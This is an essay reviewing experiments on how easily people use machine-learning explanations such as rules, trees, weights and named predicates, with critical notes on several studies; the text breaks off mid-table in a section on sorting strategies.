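Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, timed people as they used rules about the tastes and illnesses of imaginary aliens. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, extended the study to more tasks. In one domain a machine recommended food, and in the other it recommended medicine. Every question concerned a different alien, so prior knowledge was no help. Here is a simplified example:

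```
coughing or checking the news → windy
weekend and windy → fruit and grains
```

Suppose an alien is coughing at the weekend and the machine recommends an apple and rice. The reader finds "coughing" in the first line, remembers "windy", finds the line that combines it with "weekend", and checks in a dictionary on the same screen that rice is a grain. "Windy" is a new concept defined on a separate line. The experimenters could also write it out in place:

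```
weekend and (coughing or checking the news) → fruit and grains
```

Both studies varied the number of lines from 2 to 10 and the number of terms in each recommendation (2 or 5). They also varied the number of new concepts from 1 to 5, whether those concepts were defined separately or written out in place, and how many lines repeated the same conditions. Participants in the 2018 study only judged whether a recommendation agreed with the rules. Those in the 2019 study also made recommendations themselves (forward simulation) and judged whether changing one fact about the alien would change whether a recommendation was right.

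The table shows how many seconds each change added to the average correct answer.

| Change to the rules | 2018, food | 2018, medicine | 2019, food | 2019, medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.8 | 3.3 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more term in each recommendation | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One more new concept | 8.4 | 4.6 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| One more repetition of the conditions | 2.4 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
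| Concepts defined separately, not in place | 15.3 | 11.8 | 7.9 | 13.0 |

Lage and colleagues report that new concepts added about 20 seconds and length added about 10. These totals are for the whole range they tested, so the 20 seconds come from going from one concept to five. Repeated conditions had a small effect that was not statistically significant in 2019. Length had a significant effect in only one domain, which Lage and colleagues identify as food in their text, but the figures in their table point to medicine.

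In the 2018 study, eight extra lines added 26 to 30 seconds and four extra concepts added 18 to 34, so the results don't support ranking concepts so clearly above length. It is not clear why each extra line added three times as much time as in 2019, though the tasks and the layout of the rules differed.

The experimenters also made sure that readers needed every new concept to reach the answer, whereas many of the extra lines were irrelevant to the question and readers could skim them. The comparison is therefore partly between steps that people have to carry out and text that they only have to search. Designers who want rules to be quick to use should probably worry most about the number of steps between a typical question and its answer.

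### Why separate definitions were slower

Both teams expected separate definitions to save time, since they make each line shorter. They found the opposite in both domains.

Separate definitions slow people down partly because each one adds a line. These experiments averaged three concepts, which means three extra lines. At the 2018 rate, three lines would take 10 or 11 seconds, most of the 12 to 15 seconds that separate definitions added. At the 2019 rate, they would take only 3 or 4 of the 8 to 13 seconds added, so something else must also have slowed people down.

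The most likely cause is the extra lookup. When a concept is written out in place, a reader can scan for "coughing" and find the line that gives the answer. When the concept is defined on its own line, scanning for "coughing" leads only to "windy", which the reader must then remember and search for. Lage and colleagues suggest that highlighting the relevant terms might remove the disadvantage, but they did not test this.

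A definition can be worth this effort if the reader uses it many times. These readers couldn't benefit this way, because each concept appeared in only a couple of lines and the next alien came with new rules. The results therefore apply to someone who consults an unfamiliar rule once, but provide little evidence about someone who works with the same concepts every day.

### Accuracy and satisfaction

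In the 2019 study, none of the changes to the rules significantly affected accuracy. In the 2018 study, accuracy in the medicine domain fell slightly as rules got longer and rose slightly as they gained new concepts, perhaps because the concepts made people concentrate harder.

Complexity can still be harmful. The researchers told participants to put accuracy before speed, so they could compensate for a harder rule by taking longer. When the researchers imposed time limits in pilot studies, accuracy dropped sharply. A supervisor who has to act within seconds may therefore make mistakes with a rule that only slowed these participants down.

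The analysis also left out most of the people who had trouble. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 participants but analysed only 367, excluding nearly all the others for failing the practice questions. Some of those excluded may have found the rules too hard, as may some of the people Muggleton and colleagues excluded.

People mostly rated the rules that took them longer as more difficult. On a five-point scale, going from one new concept to five raised the difficulty rating by 0.7 to 1.0 points, and going from two lines to ten raised it by 0.4. But online workers earn more per hour when they finish faster, so they may have disliked the slower rules for that reason.

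The type of question also mattered. Checking a recommendation took 4 to 16 seconds longer on average than producing one. Lage and colleagues think people first worked out the answer themselves and then compared it with the recommendation. Questions about a changed fact took 9 to 21 seconds longer than producing a recommendation, and people got more of them wrong.

### When the formula hides the mistake

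The alien rules were the only source of correct answers, so people had to read them. When an explanation accompanies a prediction, people can skip the explanation, as Buçinca and colleagues suspected. They may also know something that isn't in the model.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked 1,250 people to estimate the prices of apartments in New York. Four groups had the help of a model, and a fifth had none. The model multiplied each feature by a fixed weight and added up the results. One version used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and the other used eight features. For each version, one group saw the formula and another saw only the model's output. The two versions made the same predictions for nearly all the apartments, and everybody could see all eight features.

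After ten practice apartments, people guessed what the model would predict for each new apartment, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. Those who saw the two-feature formula guessed the model's output best. Those who saw the eight-feature formula did worst, even compared with people who saw no formula. To use the eight-feature formula, a reader has to do eight simple multiplications and keep a running total. People without a formula could go by their impression of the practice apartments.

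Understanding the model better did not lead people to use it better. On ordinary apartments, people who saw the two-feature formula followed the model's predictions no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature version. All the groups with a model did better than the group without one, but they would have done better still by copying the model's predictions.

The last two apartments tested whether people could catch the model's errors. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected the error less than people who couldn't, although the formula contained its cause. A second experiment with 750 people and more typical American prices had the same result.

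Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that people were too busy with the formula to notice the odd apartment. In a third experiment, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected its mistakes better than in the first two experiments. In a fourth, some people saw a note pointing out that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared. These results are good evidence that attention was the problem. They also suggest that such notes are a simple remedy, although a designer can only provide them if the system can recognise unusual cases.

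These results show that when people also have to judge whether a rule fits the case, reading the rule competes with looking at the case. Narayanan and Lage could not have detected this effect, because their participants needed only the rules, the facts and the dictionary.

### Tables, trees and rules

The same rule can take the form of a table, a tree, a list or a paragraph. In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011), Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues compared decision tables with binary trees and two kinds of if-then rules. A decision table lists combinations of conditions with a verdict for each. In the kind they favoured, exactly one entry applies to any case. Participants classified cases, checked statements against the model and judged whether two models were equivalent. According to a survey, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches*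 (2021), tables did best on accuracy, speed, confidence and ease of use.

The participants were business students with no experience of any of the formats, and other comparisons have had different results. Lage and colleagues mention a 1992 study in which people preferred trees to tables. In another study, 50 students found trees easier to understand than rules. *RuleMatrix* (2018), which proposes a way to draw rule lists as diagrams, points out that earlier studies had always presented rules as plain text. When trees do better than rules, part of the reason may therefore be that the trees are shown as pictures.

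Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, kept the format fixed and varied the trees. They asked 69 students, data-mining experts and other computer specialists about trees that sorted animals into classes such as birds and mammals. The trees had between 3 and 11 leaves, the endpoints that give a verdict. The researchers also recorded question depth, which is how far down the tree a person must go to answer a given question.

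Question depth mattered most. When people classified animals, deeper questions significantly increased the time they took in 13 of 18 comparisons and the difficulty they reported in 16 of 18. Extra leaves also slowed people down, unless the question was trivially shallow. These findings support the earlier point that readers of Shapiro's chess questions can forget each one once they have answered it. They also fit the results with the aliens, where a concept that people had to use added more time than a line they could skip.

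A large tree can be easier to use than a smaller one if most cases end near the top of the large tree and the common cases end at the bottom of the smaller one. Piltaver and colleagues propose judging a tree by a weighted sum of the depths of its leaves instead of by the number of leaves.

Their results also depended on the task. Participants classified animals correctly 98 percent of the time, but when asked to find a property that was unusual for a class, such as not flying for a bird, they were right only 73 percent of the time. Finding an unusual property requires comparing branches of the tree, not just following one path. Experts scored 89 percent on this task and students 64 percent, while the two groups were nearly equal at checking statements against a tree. A trial in which people only classify cases could easily miss such a difference.

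People did worse with ordinary prose than with more structured formats when researchers compared them. In *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021), 231 people predicted what a software agent would do. They did best with a decision tree, less well with a short program and worst with text. In the pilot studies for the alien experiments, people also seemed to follow lists of rules more easily than paragraphs.

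Format matters less when the question is easy. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) compared an equation with three simplified rules as ways to present models of loans and fraud. People correctly identified the effect of a given condition 92 to 100 percent of the time with every format, which left little room for differences in understanding. Finance and risk professionals preferred a rule that gives the direction of each effect in 57 percent of their assessments, while AI researchers preferred points-based formats in 72 percent of theirs.

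### Rules that people forget and weights that they keep

*Rules or Weights?* (2026) compared decision trees with formulas like those used for the apartments. In the study, 340 people tried to predict how a small neural network would classify wines by quality or mushrooms as edible or not. Some had a decision tree that approximated the network, some had a list of weights, and some had a mixture of both. Each person made some predictions with the explanation in view and others from memory.

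With the tree in view, people were right about 79 percent of the time for mushrooms and 75 percent for wine. From memory, they were right 64 percent of the time for both. People given weights did about equally well whether they had the weights in view or worked from memory.

Interviews with 24 students suggest why. To use a tree from memory, a person has to recall the right property, its threshold and the branch to take next, and one mistake can lead to the wrong answer. Many of the students given weights ignored the exact numbers and remembered only that a wide mushroom, for example, pointed towards one type and a tall one towards the other. This rough version was easy to remember and often good enough.

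The better format also depended on the data. With the explanation in view, people scored 79 percent on mushrooms using the tree and 66 percent using weights. From memory, they scored 72 percent on wine using weights and 64 percent using the tree. The researchers attribute this partly to the wine data, in which the properties' effects came closer to simply adding together, and partly to the mushroom tree being smaller.

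*Rules or Weights?* therefore suggests that the best format depends on whether people can see the explanation while they use it. A tree may suit an operator who can keep it on the screen, while weights may suit someone who has to work from memory, provided that a weighted sum describes the task well. Comparisons made only with the explanation in view would not reveal this difference.

People also made mistakes with the explanation in front of them. Both explanations matched the network's output on 90 percent of the cases, so anyone who followed one without a mistake would have scored 90 percent. People using the tree scored 11 to 15 points below that, and people using weights for mushrooms scored 24 points below. All of them had passed a comprehension test that another 300 people had failed.

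Reducing trees from three levels of questions to two made no significant difference, and neither did reducing the number of weights from six to three. This suggests that removing one level from an already small tree may achieve little, which is consistent with the results of Piltaver and colleagues, who tested a wider range of depths, from one to seven.

### Complex algorithms with simple behaviour

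These experiments all measured the length of the explanation on the page. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, argue that an algorithm's size matters much less than whether its behaviour matches a concept people already have. A language model that ranks posts by how well they are written performs a very large calculation, but a reader can predict most of its rankings using only the concept of good writing.

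One proposal is that people can predict an algorithm if and only if its concept is available, compact and aligned. An available concept comes to mind easily, and people can treat a compact one as a single idea. A concept is aligned when the algorithm applies it in the same way as the person does.

The researchers tested this with 1,250 people and 25 algorithms for ranking political posts on social media. Each person saw a feed ranked by one algorithm, practised with feedback, and then predicted which of two new posts it would rank higher. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. People averaged 85 percent for algorithms that met all three conditions and 54 percent for the rest. Even for the hardest algorithm in the first group, people scored 80 percent, compared with 62 percent for the easiest in the second.

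Ranking posts by toxicity, as judged by a neural network, was among the predictable algorithms, while ranking them by the share of commas in their punctuation was not, even though that takes only a simple count. So the number of parameters or lines of code is a poor guide to how hard an algorithm is to predict. This extends Miller's idea of a chunk from items on a list to the behaviour of a whole program.

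The evidence for compactness is less direct than it appears from the averages. The researchers decided which algorithms were compact, and some of the others were contrived, such as one that subtracted twenty times the number of reposts from the number of likes and divided the result by the number of views. Someone who wrongly believed that replies mattered could also get full marks, because ranking the test posts by likes always gave the same order as ranking them by replies.

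Nobody in this experiment saw an explanation, so it mainly tested how well people could find a rule. Only 133 of the 1,250 participants described the rule correctly or nearly so, but those who described it completely were right 97.5 percent of the time. This suggests that most people had more trouble finding the rule than applying it. Giving another group the rule in writing would have shown which rules were also hard to apply. The comma rule would presumably have become easy, since people only needed to think of it, but the formula with likes, reposts and views would still have required arithmetic for every post.

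## Does naming the parts of a rule make it easier to use?

Whether naming part of a rule helps depends largely on the predicate behind the name, because some predicates take far more effort to use than others. Readers of the alien rules took longer for every concept that had its own definition, but Shapiro's experts named the parts of their chess rules to make them readable.

### What makes a predicate simple?

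One factor is the number of arguments, the things a predicate relates. *won(B)* has one argument and describes a property of a board. *father(X,Y)* has two, so the reader also has to remember their order. In the family experiment by Muggleton and colleagues, some students who recognised the *grandparent* relation called it "grandchildren", which is the same relation read backwards. The cognitive cost formula of Ai and colleagues adds at least one unit for each argument.

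A rule can reduce this load by fixing some of the arguments. The predicate for counting pairs in the Island Game, *number_of_pairs*, has three arguments: the board, the player and the count. The learned rules always fill in the last two. For example, *number_of_pairs(B,x,2)* means "X has exactly two pairs on board B", so the reader only has to think about the board.

Familiarity matters too. Muggleton and colleagues call a predicate "public" for a group if everyone in the group already has it in their background knowledge, and "private" otherwise. *Parent* is public for English speakers, while *p1* is private until the reader recognises it.

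Finally, a predicate with one argument and a familiar meaning can still be hard to check. Checking "X has won" takes a glance at the board, but checking "X can force a win" may take a long search.

### How an invented predicate shortens a rule

*Great-grandparent* goes back three generations, and each step can go through a father or a mother. A definition that uses only *father* and *mother* therefore needs 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 clauses. With *parent* as an invented predicate, three are enough: the two clauses that define *parent*, as in the short *grandparent* program, and this one:

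```
great_grandparent(X,Y) :- parent(X,A), parent(A,B), parent(B,Y).
```

The saving grows quickly with the number of generations, $k$. Without *parent*, the definition has $2^k$ clauses and $3(k+1)2^k$ symbols, counting predicates and variables. With *parent*, it always has three clauses and has $3(k+1)+12$ symbols.

| Relation | Clauses without *parent* | Clauses with *parent* | Symbols without *parent* | Symbols with *parent* |
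|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 2 | 3 | 18 | 21 |
| Grandparent | 4 | 3 | 36 | 21 |
| Great-grandparent | 8 | 3 | 96 | 24 |
| Great-great-grandparent | 16 | 3 | 240 | 27 |

*Grandfather* gets longer because it uses *parent* only once, which doesn't make up for the two clauses that define it.

Part of the saving comes from the notation. Clauses in these programs cannot contain "or", so every choice between *father* and *mother* doubles the number of clauses. If a clause could contain "father or mother", *great-grandparent* would fit on one line with 21 symbols, three fewer than the version with the invented predicate. The reader would still have to notice that the same phrase appears three times.

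### The family tree experiment

In the first experiment by Muggleton and colleagues, 78 students answered seven questions about each of the four family programs, with a family tree and a list of facts in front of them. They also suggested a meaningful name for each program.

The experiment varied three things. Half the students saw familiar names, such as *father*, *mother* and *john*, while the others saw *q1*, *q2* and two-letter codes. Some had to suggest a name for the program before answering the questions and others afterwards. Some saw a program that included the invented predicate and others saw one without it. Each of the eight combinations had only about ten students for any one program.

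Students who saw familiar names in the programs scored higher on average on all four. The advantage was statistically significant only for *grandfather*, at about 1.6 questions out of seven (p = 0.03), and was close to significant for *great-grandparent*, at 1.1 questions (p = 0.069). For *grandfather*, the advantage also depended on whether the program included the invented predicate (p = 0.017).

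That last result is hard to interpret because the two *grandfather* programs in the article don't mean the same thing. The version without the invented predicate requires X to be a man. The version with it reads *p1(X,Z), father(Z,Y)*, so X can be a woman as long as her son is Y's father, and Matilda counts as Harry's grandfather. If students saw the program as printed, this may also be why only 28 of the 78 named it correctly, compared with 50 for *grandparent*.

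The evidence that the invented predicate helps is weaker than the evidence that familiar names do. Among students given programs with unfamiliar names who answered the questions before naming the program, those with the invented predicate scored about 1.6 questions higher on *great-grandparent* (p = 0.09). We would expect it to help most here, because the rule is at its longest and nothing else on the page hints at its meaning. But the difference is between two groups of about ten people and was picked out from many possible comparisons, so it could easily be due to chance. On *ancestor*, where the invented predicate saves only three symbols and no clauses, students with unfamiliar names did best without it.

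The clearest differences were between students who worked out what a program meant and those who didn't:

| Relation | Students who named it correctly | Their average score out of 7 | Average with a wrong name | Average with no name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 28 | 6.68 | 5.15 | 4.75 |
| Grandparent | 50 | 6.56 | 5.04 | 3.40 |
| Great-grandparent | 54 | 6.76 | 5.78 | 3.00 |
| Ancestor | 32 | 5.75 | 3.08 | 2.86 |

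The difference between correct and wrong names was significant for all four programs (p < 0.001).

### Does finding the right name cause people to understand?

Recognising a concept could help because a student who realises that *p* means *grandparent* can stop working through the clauses and read the answer off the family tree. This would help most with *ancestor*, whose recursive clause is laborious to follow, and *ancestor* did have the largest gap. Students who gave it a wrong name scored at about chance level. On the other three programs, students who gave a wrong name still scored between 5 and 6, so many of them could evidently apply a rule without knowing what it was for.

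But the same pattern would appear if naming had no effect. Students who are good at Prolog, or who try harder, will probably do better at both naming a program and answering questions about it. For example, someone who can't follow recursion will struggle both to name *ancestor* and to answer questions about it. Students who answered the questions first may also have worked out what the program meant while answering them, which then helped them name it.

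Varying when students had to suggest a name was a way to separate these explanations. Asking for the name first brought no general improvement. This is evidence that simply telling people to think of a name doesn't generally help, but only weak evidence that having a name doesn't help. Being asked for a name helps only if it leads more people to find the right one, and the article doesn't compare how many did so in the two groups. Students may also look for a name without being told to. In a pilot study with 16 computer science students in London, about a third made notes, and some of the notes showed that students had named the predicates before answering.

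A more direct test would give the correct name to half the readers. The family experiment didn't do this. Even the students who were shown familiar names saw *p* and *p1* instead of *grandparent* and *parent*.

*Providing Information About Implemented Algorithms Improves Program Comprehension* (Neumüller, Raschke and Tichy, 2025) came closer to such a test, using ordinary computer code. The 56 students, researchers and professional developers who took part worked on four exercises in a program for running a supermarket chain. They had to say what the code did in two exercises, and find and repair a fault in the other two. Half the participants saw a comment above the relevant code that named the algorithm, such as "Levenshtein Distance", a measure of how much two words differ, and linked to its Wikipedia article.

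People with these labels scored 30.1 out of 40.5 on average, compared with 25.8 for the others (p = 0.040). The labels didn't make them faster. Both groups took about 77 minutes, though many participants used all the time available. People with a medium amount of programming experience gained the most, 8.3 points, compared with 4.1 for the least experienced and 2.3 for the most experienced. Neumüller and colleagues expected experts to gain little, since they can often recognise an algorithm without help. They suspect that the exercises overwhelmed some of the beginners.

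This is better evidence that a name can cause understanding, because the researchers decided who received one. But the label came with a link to an explanation, so the name alone may not explain the benefit. Several participants said they had used it to look up pseudocode or a reference implementation.

Names also help people who are still looking for a rule. Zettersten and Lupyan (2020), in *Finding categories through words*, asked people to sort three-coloured circles into two categories. One colour in each circle always identified its category. In the first experiment, 25 people saw colours that are easy to name, such as blue and orange, and 25 saw colours that people describe in many different ways. The researchers chose two sets whose colours were about equally easy to tell apart. The people who saw easily named colours learned the categories faster and more accurately, by about one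 standard deviation.

Six further experiments with colours and shapes had similar results. In the last, the hard-to-name shapes were rotated versions of the easy-to-name ones, which rules out most differences in the shapes themselves. The advantage for easy-to-name shapes was smaller but still present (0.46 standard deviations). Zettersten and Lupyan suggest that "it is about redness" is an easier hypothesis to form than one about a "pinkish-purplish" colour.

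The reader's vocabulary also seems to matter. *Nameability Supports Rule-Based Category Learning* (2023) reports a similar experiment with 90 adults and 97 children aged four to six. Both groups did better with easily named colours, and children who knew more of the words for the hard-to-name colours did better with those colours. A predicate can therefore be simple for one reader and hard for another, although these experiments tested finding a rule rather than applying one that someone else has written.

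### Counting instead of looking ahead

*Parent* shortens the text of a rule, but a reader still has to take the same steps through the family tree. The pair-counting predicate in the Island Game removes steps. Ai and colleagues call it an "executional shortcut", and the rule for winning in two moves shows how it works. As a single clause, it reads:

```
win_2(A,B) :- move(A,B), number_of_pairs(B,x,2), number_of_pairs(B,o,0).
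```

O can't win on the next turn because it has no pair on board B, and it can't block both of X's pairs. Counting each player's pairs is therefore enough to show that X can win, which would otherwise require looking ahead.

Suppose four squares are empty after X's move. O has four possible replies, and X has three possible moves after each, so a player who looks ahead systematically may have to check eight lines on each of 12 boards for a win. A player who counts pairs checks eight lines on just the board that X's move produces, and doesn't have to imagine any later boards.

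The researchers supplied this predicate. The learning program, MIPlain, also invented predicates, but these are less useful to a reader. Its rule for winning in three moves includes *win_3_1*, *win_3_2*, *win_3_3* and *win_3_4*, each of which appears in only one clause besides its own definition. They split a long rule into clauses with no more than two conditions, the limit set by MIPlain's templates. A reader gains nothing from the four extra names, and Ai and colleagues removed this redundancy before writing the explanations.

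The training screens in the trial marked pairs in bold, which made the predicate easier to check than on a plain board.

### Why definitions slowed the readers of the alien rules

These results seem to conflict with those of Lage and Narayanan, whose readers took longer when concepts had separate definitions. But the experiments differed in ways that should affect whether a definition helps readers overall.

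One difference is reuse. The *great-grandparent* rule uses *parent* three times, and students applied it to seven questions, while readers of the alien rules hardly reused a concept at all. The alien rules could also contain "or", so writing a concept out in place made a line longer but didn't multiply the number of lines. Naming a concept therefore didn't bring the reduction in lines that makes an invented predicate attractive in a logic program.

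The alien concepts were also new to everyone. A reader who recognises *p1* as *parent* can then ignore its definition, but someone who reads that an alien is "windy" has to look back at the definition.

Separate definitions slowed Lage and Narayanan's readers by several seconds but had no clear effect on their accuracy, while the possible benefit in the family experiment was in accuracy. Both effects could occur with the same rule, since a definition may take time to look up and still prevent mistakes. A named part is likely to help when the rule uses it often or when the reader already knows the concept. A concept that is new, appears once and only stands for a short phrase is probably better written out in place.

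### Names that mislead

When *p1* has a familiar name, readers may rely on what they already know instead of reading the definition. This saves effort if the name fits, but can cause mistakes if it is slightly wrong. For example, if somebody labels *p1* "ancestor", the rule appears to define a grandparent as an ancestor of an ancestor, which would include great-grandparents and everyone before them.

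Naming a *parent* predicate "ancestor" is a realistic mistake. In *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models*, Gentili, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) removed the names of predicates from rules and asked seven language models to name them. Six models suggested *parent* when they saw only the *grandparent* rule. When they saw a larger set of family rules, five suggested *parent* and one suggested "ancestor". Fourteen people judged the suggestions for the larger set, and *parent* got the highest total, but eight of them also gave "ancestor" full or half marks.

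Three of the seven models again reversed the direction of a relation, giving a predicate that meant "is a divisor of" a name like "is divisible by". The human judges picked the right name, but the models acting as judges did not. Gentili and colleagues considered the method unsuccessful on a real set of rules about the structure of chemical compounds, although it had to name 24 predicates at once. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones would presumably make fewer mistakes. The study tested only whether the names were right, not whether they helped anybody use a rule.

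Research on computer code shows that a bad name can cancel out the benefit of naming. In *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension*, Avidan and Feitelson (2017) gave nine professional developers six pieces of real code, either with the original variable names or with single letters. For three of the six, the original names gave no significant advantage, which the researchers attributed to poor and even misleading names. With nine developers, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in either direction.

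Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, tested misleading names directly. Fifty computer science students predicted the output of short functions with the original variable names, meaningless names or plausible names borrowed from unrelated code:

| Names | Correct, JavaScript | Correct, Python |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 29 of 67 (43%) | 24 of 64 (38%) |
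| Meaningless | 10 of 47 (21%) | 31 of 59 (53%) |
| Misleading | 16 of 61 (26%) | 30 of 60 (50%) |

Students did much better with the original names in JavaScript but worse with them in Python. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the original Python names encouraged quick guesses and that removing them made students trace the code. Students took about 140 seconds on average with the original code and roughly a minute longer with the altered versions. With misleading names, correct answers tended to be slower than wrong ones, as we would expect if students who trusted the names answered quickly and wrongly.

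The researchers didn't test whether these differences in accuracy were significant, and each language had only ten functions, so the Python result may not replicate. Meaningless names did no better than misleading ones in JavaScript and only slightly better in Python. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that a misleading name is worse than none.

*On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) notes that its tests, which use deliberately bad names, can't show how often names cause trouble in everyday work. *Exploring Code Comprehension in Scientific Programming* (2025) surveyed research scientists who write code, and 50 of 57 said that names led to misunderstandings or errors at least sometimes. People had chosen those names for code they presumably understood. An invented predicate is harder to name well because whoever names it must first work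 out what it means. Readers who trust the name may never check whether it is right.

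## Does it help to teach the simple parts first?

A name helps only readers who know the concept behind it, but a teacher can teach that concept first. Researchers have tested this with two kinds of problem, sorting fruit by weight and working out an invented causal rule. In both, people did better when they met the simpler part first. The evidence from the causal rule is stronger, because the order of the fruit lessons also changed how recently people had practised.

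### What an extra concept costs

A concept learned earlier can shorten the next rule, but it also adds one more predicate to choose from at every step. By the formula from the cognitive window, a learner with $p$ predicates and $m$ templates of at most $j$ conditions has $(m\,p^{1+j})^n$ candidate programs of $n$ clauses. Suppose that $c$ extra predicates make the rule $k$ clauses shorter. The space becomes

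$$(m\,(p+c)^{1+j})^{n-k}$$

Taking logarithms, the new space is smaller than the old one when

$$(n-k)\,[\ln m + (1+j)\ln(p+c)] < n\,[\ln m + (1+j)\ln p]$$

Cropper (2019), in *Playgol*, gives a simpler condition that leaves out the templates:

$$n\ln p > (n-k)\ln(p+c)$$

Whenever this holds, the longer condition holds too, because a shorter program also needs fewer choices of template. The simpler condition can be rearranged as $p + c < p^{\,n/(n-k)}$, which gives the largest number of extra predicates that a given saving is worth. For a rule that needs five clauses with five predicates, the limits are:

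| Clauses saved | Extra predicates the saving is worth |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 9 |
| 3 | 50 |
| 4 | 3,119 |

Using fewer clauses shortens the search a lot, because the search grows exponentially with the number of clauses. But a concept that doesn't shorten the rule only makes the search longer, however simple it is.

Cropper used this trade-off to improve an ILP system. Playgol generates random practice tasks, solves what it can and stores the solutions as new predicates. In one experiment, the tasks were to write programs that made a robot move a ball around a 5 × 5 grid. Playgol solved 12 percent of them without practice and nearly all of them after 1,000 practice tasks.

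The robot had six basic actions. If each practice task had added one predicate, the additions would have reduced the search only for programs that shrank to about a quarter of their length, for example from four clauses to one, since $6^4$ is 1,296. Most of the stored predicates would be irrelevant to any one task. A computer can keep them all, but a person has to learn and remember each one, and the formula doesn't include that effort.

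### Merging and sorting

Ai and colleagues applied the same reasoning to people learning merge sort, a standard computer algorithm built on the simpler operation of merging. To merge two rows of fruit that are each in order of weight, the learner repeatedly compares the lightest fruit left in each row and moves the lighter one to the end of a new row. When one row runs out, the learner adds the rest of the other. To sort a whole pile, the learner treats each fruit as a row of one and merges rows until one remains. With weights of 4, 6, 5, 2, 3 and 1, the first round produces the rows 4–6, 2–5 and 1–3. The second produces 2–4–5–6 and leaves 1–3 unchanged, and a final merge puts all six in order.

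Metagol_O, a version of Metagol that also searches for efficient programs, learned a sorting rule with three clauses once it had the predicate *merger*, which merges two rows. The first clause uses *merger* and continues sorting. The second puts the merged rows back on the list for another round, and the third stops when only one row is left. A learner without *merger* needs five clauses, because it has to replace the first clause with three, one each for taking two rows apart, comparing two items and adding the leftovers.

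The program started with five actions and two templates, each with two conditions. Counting only those actions, there are 2 × 5³ = 250 possible clauses and 250⁵, or about $10^{12}$, possible five-clause programs. Adding *merger* as a sixth predicate gives 432 possible clauses and 432³, or about 81 million, possible three-clause programs. Ai and colleagues also count the names of the learned predicates, which gives larger totals but a similar reduction.

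A person who starts with merging also has to learn that rule, which takes another three clauses. The two lessons together contain six clauses, one more than the direct route, but they require far less search. The learner finishes one search before starting the other, so the numbers of candidates add instead of multiplying. By the same count, merging has 250³ candidates, or about 16 million. This brings the total to less than 100 million, about a ten-thousandth of the direct search.

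This is a reason to separate out a part even if the final rule uses it only once, as the sorter does with *merger*. A definition that is used once is mostly an extra lookup for someone who only reads the finished rule, as in the alien experiments, but it gives someone who has to find the rule a smaller search.

Ai and colleagues express the advantage in terms of examples as well as search. A standard result in learning theory gives a number of examples that is enough to keep the error rate below $\epsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$, when the learner picks any rule that fits them:

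$$\frac{1}{\epsilon}\left(\ln|H| + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

Here $|H|$ is the size of the hypothesis space. For an error rate of 10 percent and a probability of 95 percent, the direct route needs about 306 examples and the sorter with *merger* needs about 212. This reduction is much smaller than the one in search, and people in the trial practised on only four sorting problems. If the theory explains any benefit to them, the easier search is the more likely reason.

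### The fruit trial

The trial hid the numbers behind pictures of fruit, so people could tell which of two fruits was heavier only by weighing them on a balance. For merging, they chose between two possible results. For sorting problems, which had 6 to 10 fruits each, they entered the whole order themselves. During sorting practice they also saw how many weighings a robot had needed, and the instructions encouraged them to use fewer.

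Half the participants learned merging first and half learned sorting first. Within each half, some saw explanations of merging based on the machine's rules, in pictures and short sentences, while the others saw blank boxes instead. Nobody saw explanations of sorting, because these would have given away merging to the people who had not learned it yet.

Ai and colleagues recruited 124 people online and analysed the 79 whose scores on an abstract reasoning test were within one standard deviation of the mean, which left about 20 in each of the four groups. The sorting score was the rank correlation between a person's order and the correct one. A perfect order scores 1, and putting the heaviest of six fruits third, with the others in the right order, scores 0.657. If the correlation was negative, the researchers dropped the minus sign and halved the result, in case the person had sorted in the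 wrong direction.

People who learned merging first did better on the sorting test (F = 10.4, p = 0.001). The scores reported for each strategy imply that they averaged about 0.79, while people who learned sorting first averaged about 0.70. The explanations had no significant effect on merging or sorting, and did not significantly change the effect of order. Among people who learned merging first, the implied average was lower with explanations (0.75) than without (0.83).

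The p-value for order may be too low. The spread of scores suggests that the test treated all 632 answers as independent, but each person gave eight of them, and some people are presumably better at sorting than others.

The timing is a bigger problem, because everyone took the sorting test last. People who learned merging first took it almost straight after practicing sorting, while the others had a merging lesson and a merging test in between. This second group may have done worse simply because their sorting practice was less recent, and Ai and colleagues acknowledge that they could not completely eliminate such effects. The merging-first groups had also answered 11 questions with the balance before their first sorting problem, which may have made their sorting practice more productive.

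All four groups had taken the merging lesson before the sorting test. If the lesson helped by making merging available for the sorting rule, people who took it second could have used merging too, unless they had already settled on another method. A group that first used the balance for an unrelated task, with the same gap before the test, would have shown how much of the difference came from merging itself.

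### Did people rediscover divide-and-conquer?

Merge sort is a divide-and-conquer method, which splits a problem into smaller ones and combines the results. Ai and colleagues conclude that teaching merging first led people to rediscover such methods. They base this on comparing the order in which people weighed the fruits with the comparisons made by 24 versions of standard sorting algorithms.

Quick sort, another divide-and-conquer method, picks one fruit, separates the rest into lighter and heavier ones, and does the same with each group. Insertion sort adds one fruit at a time to a growing row. Dictionary sort does this too, but finds the right place by starting from the middle of the row and repeatedly halving the search, much as people look up a word. The table shows the strategy whose use grew most in each group:

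| First lesson | Explanations | Strategy | Share of answers, practice to test | People who used it at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
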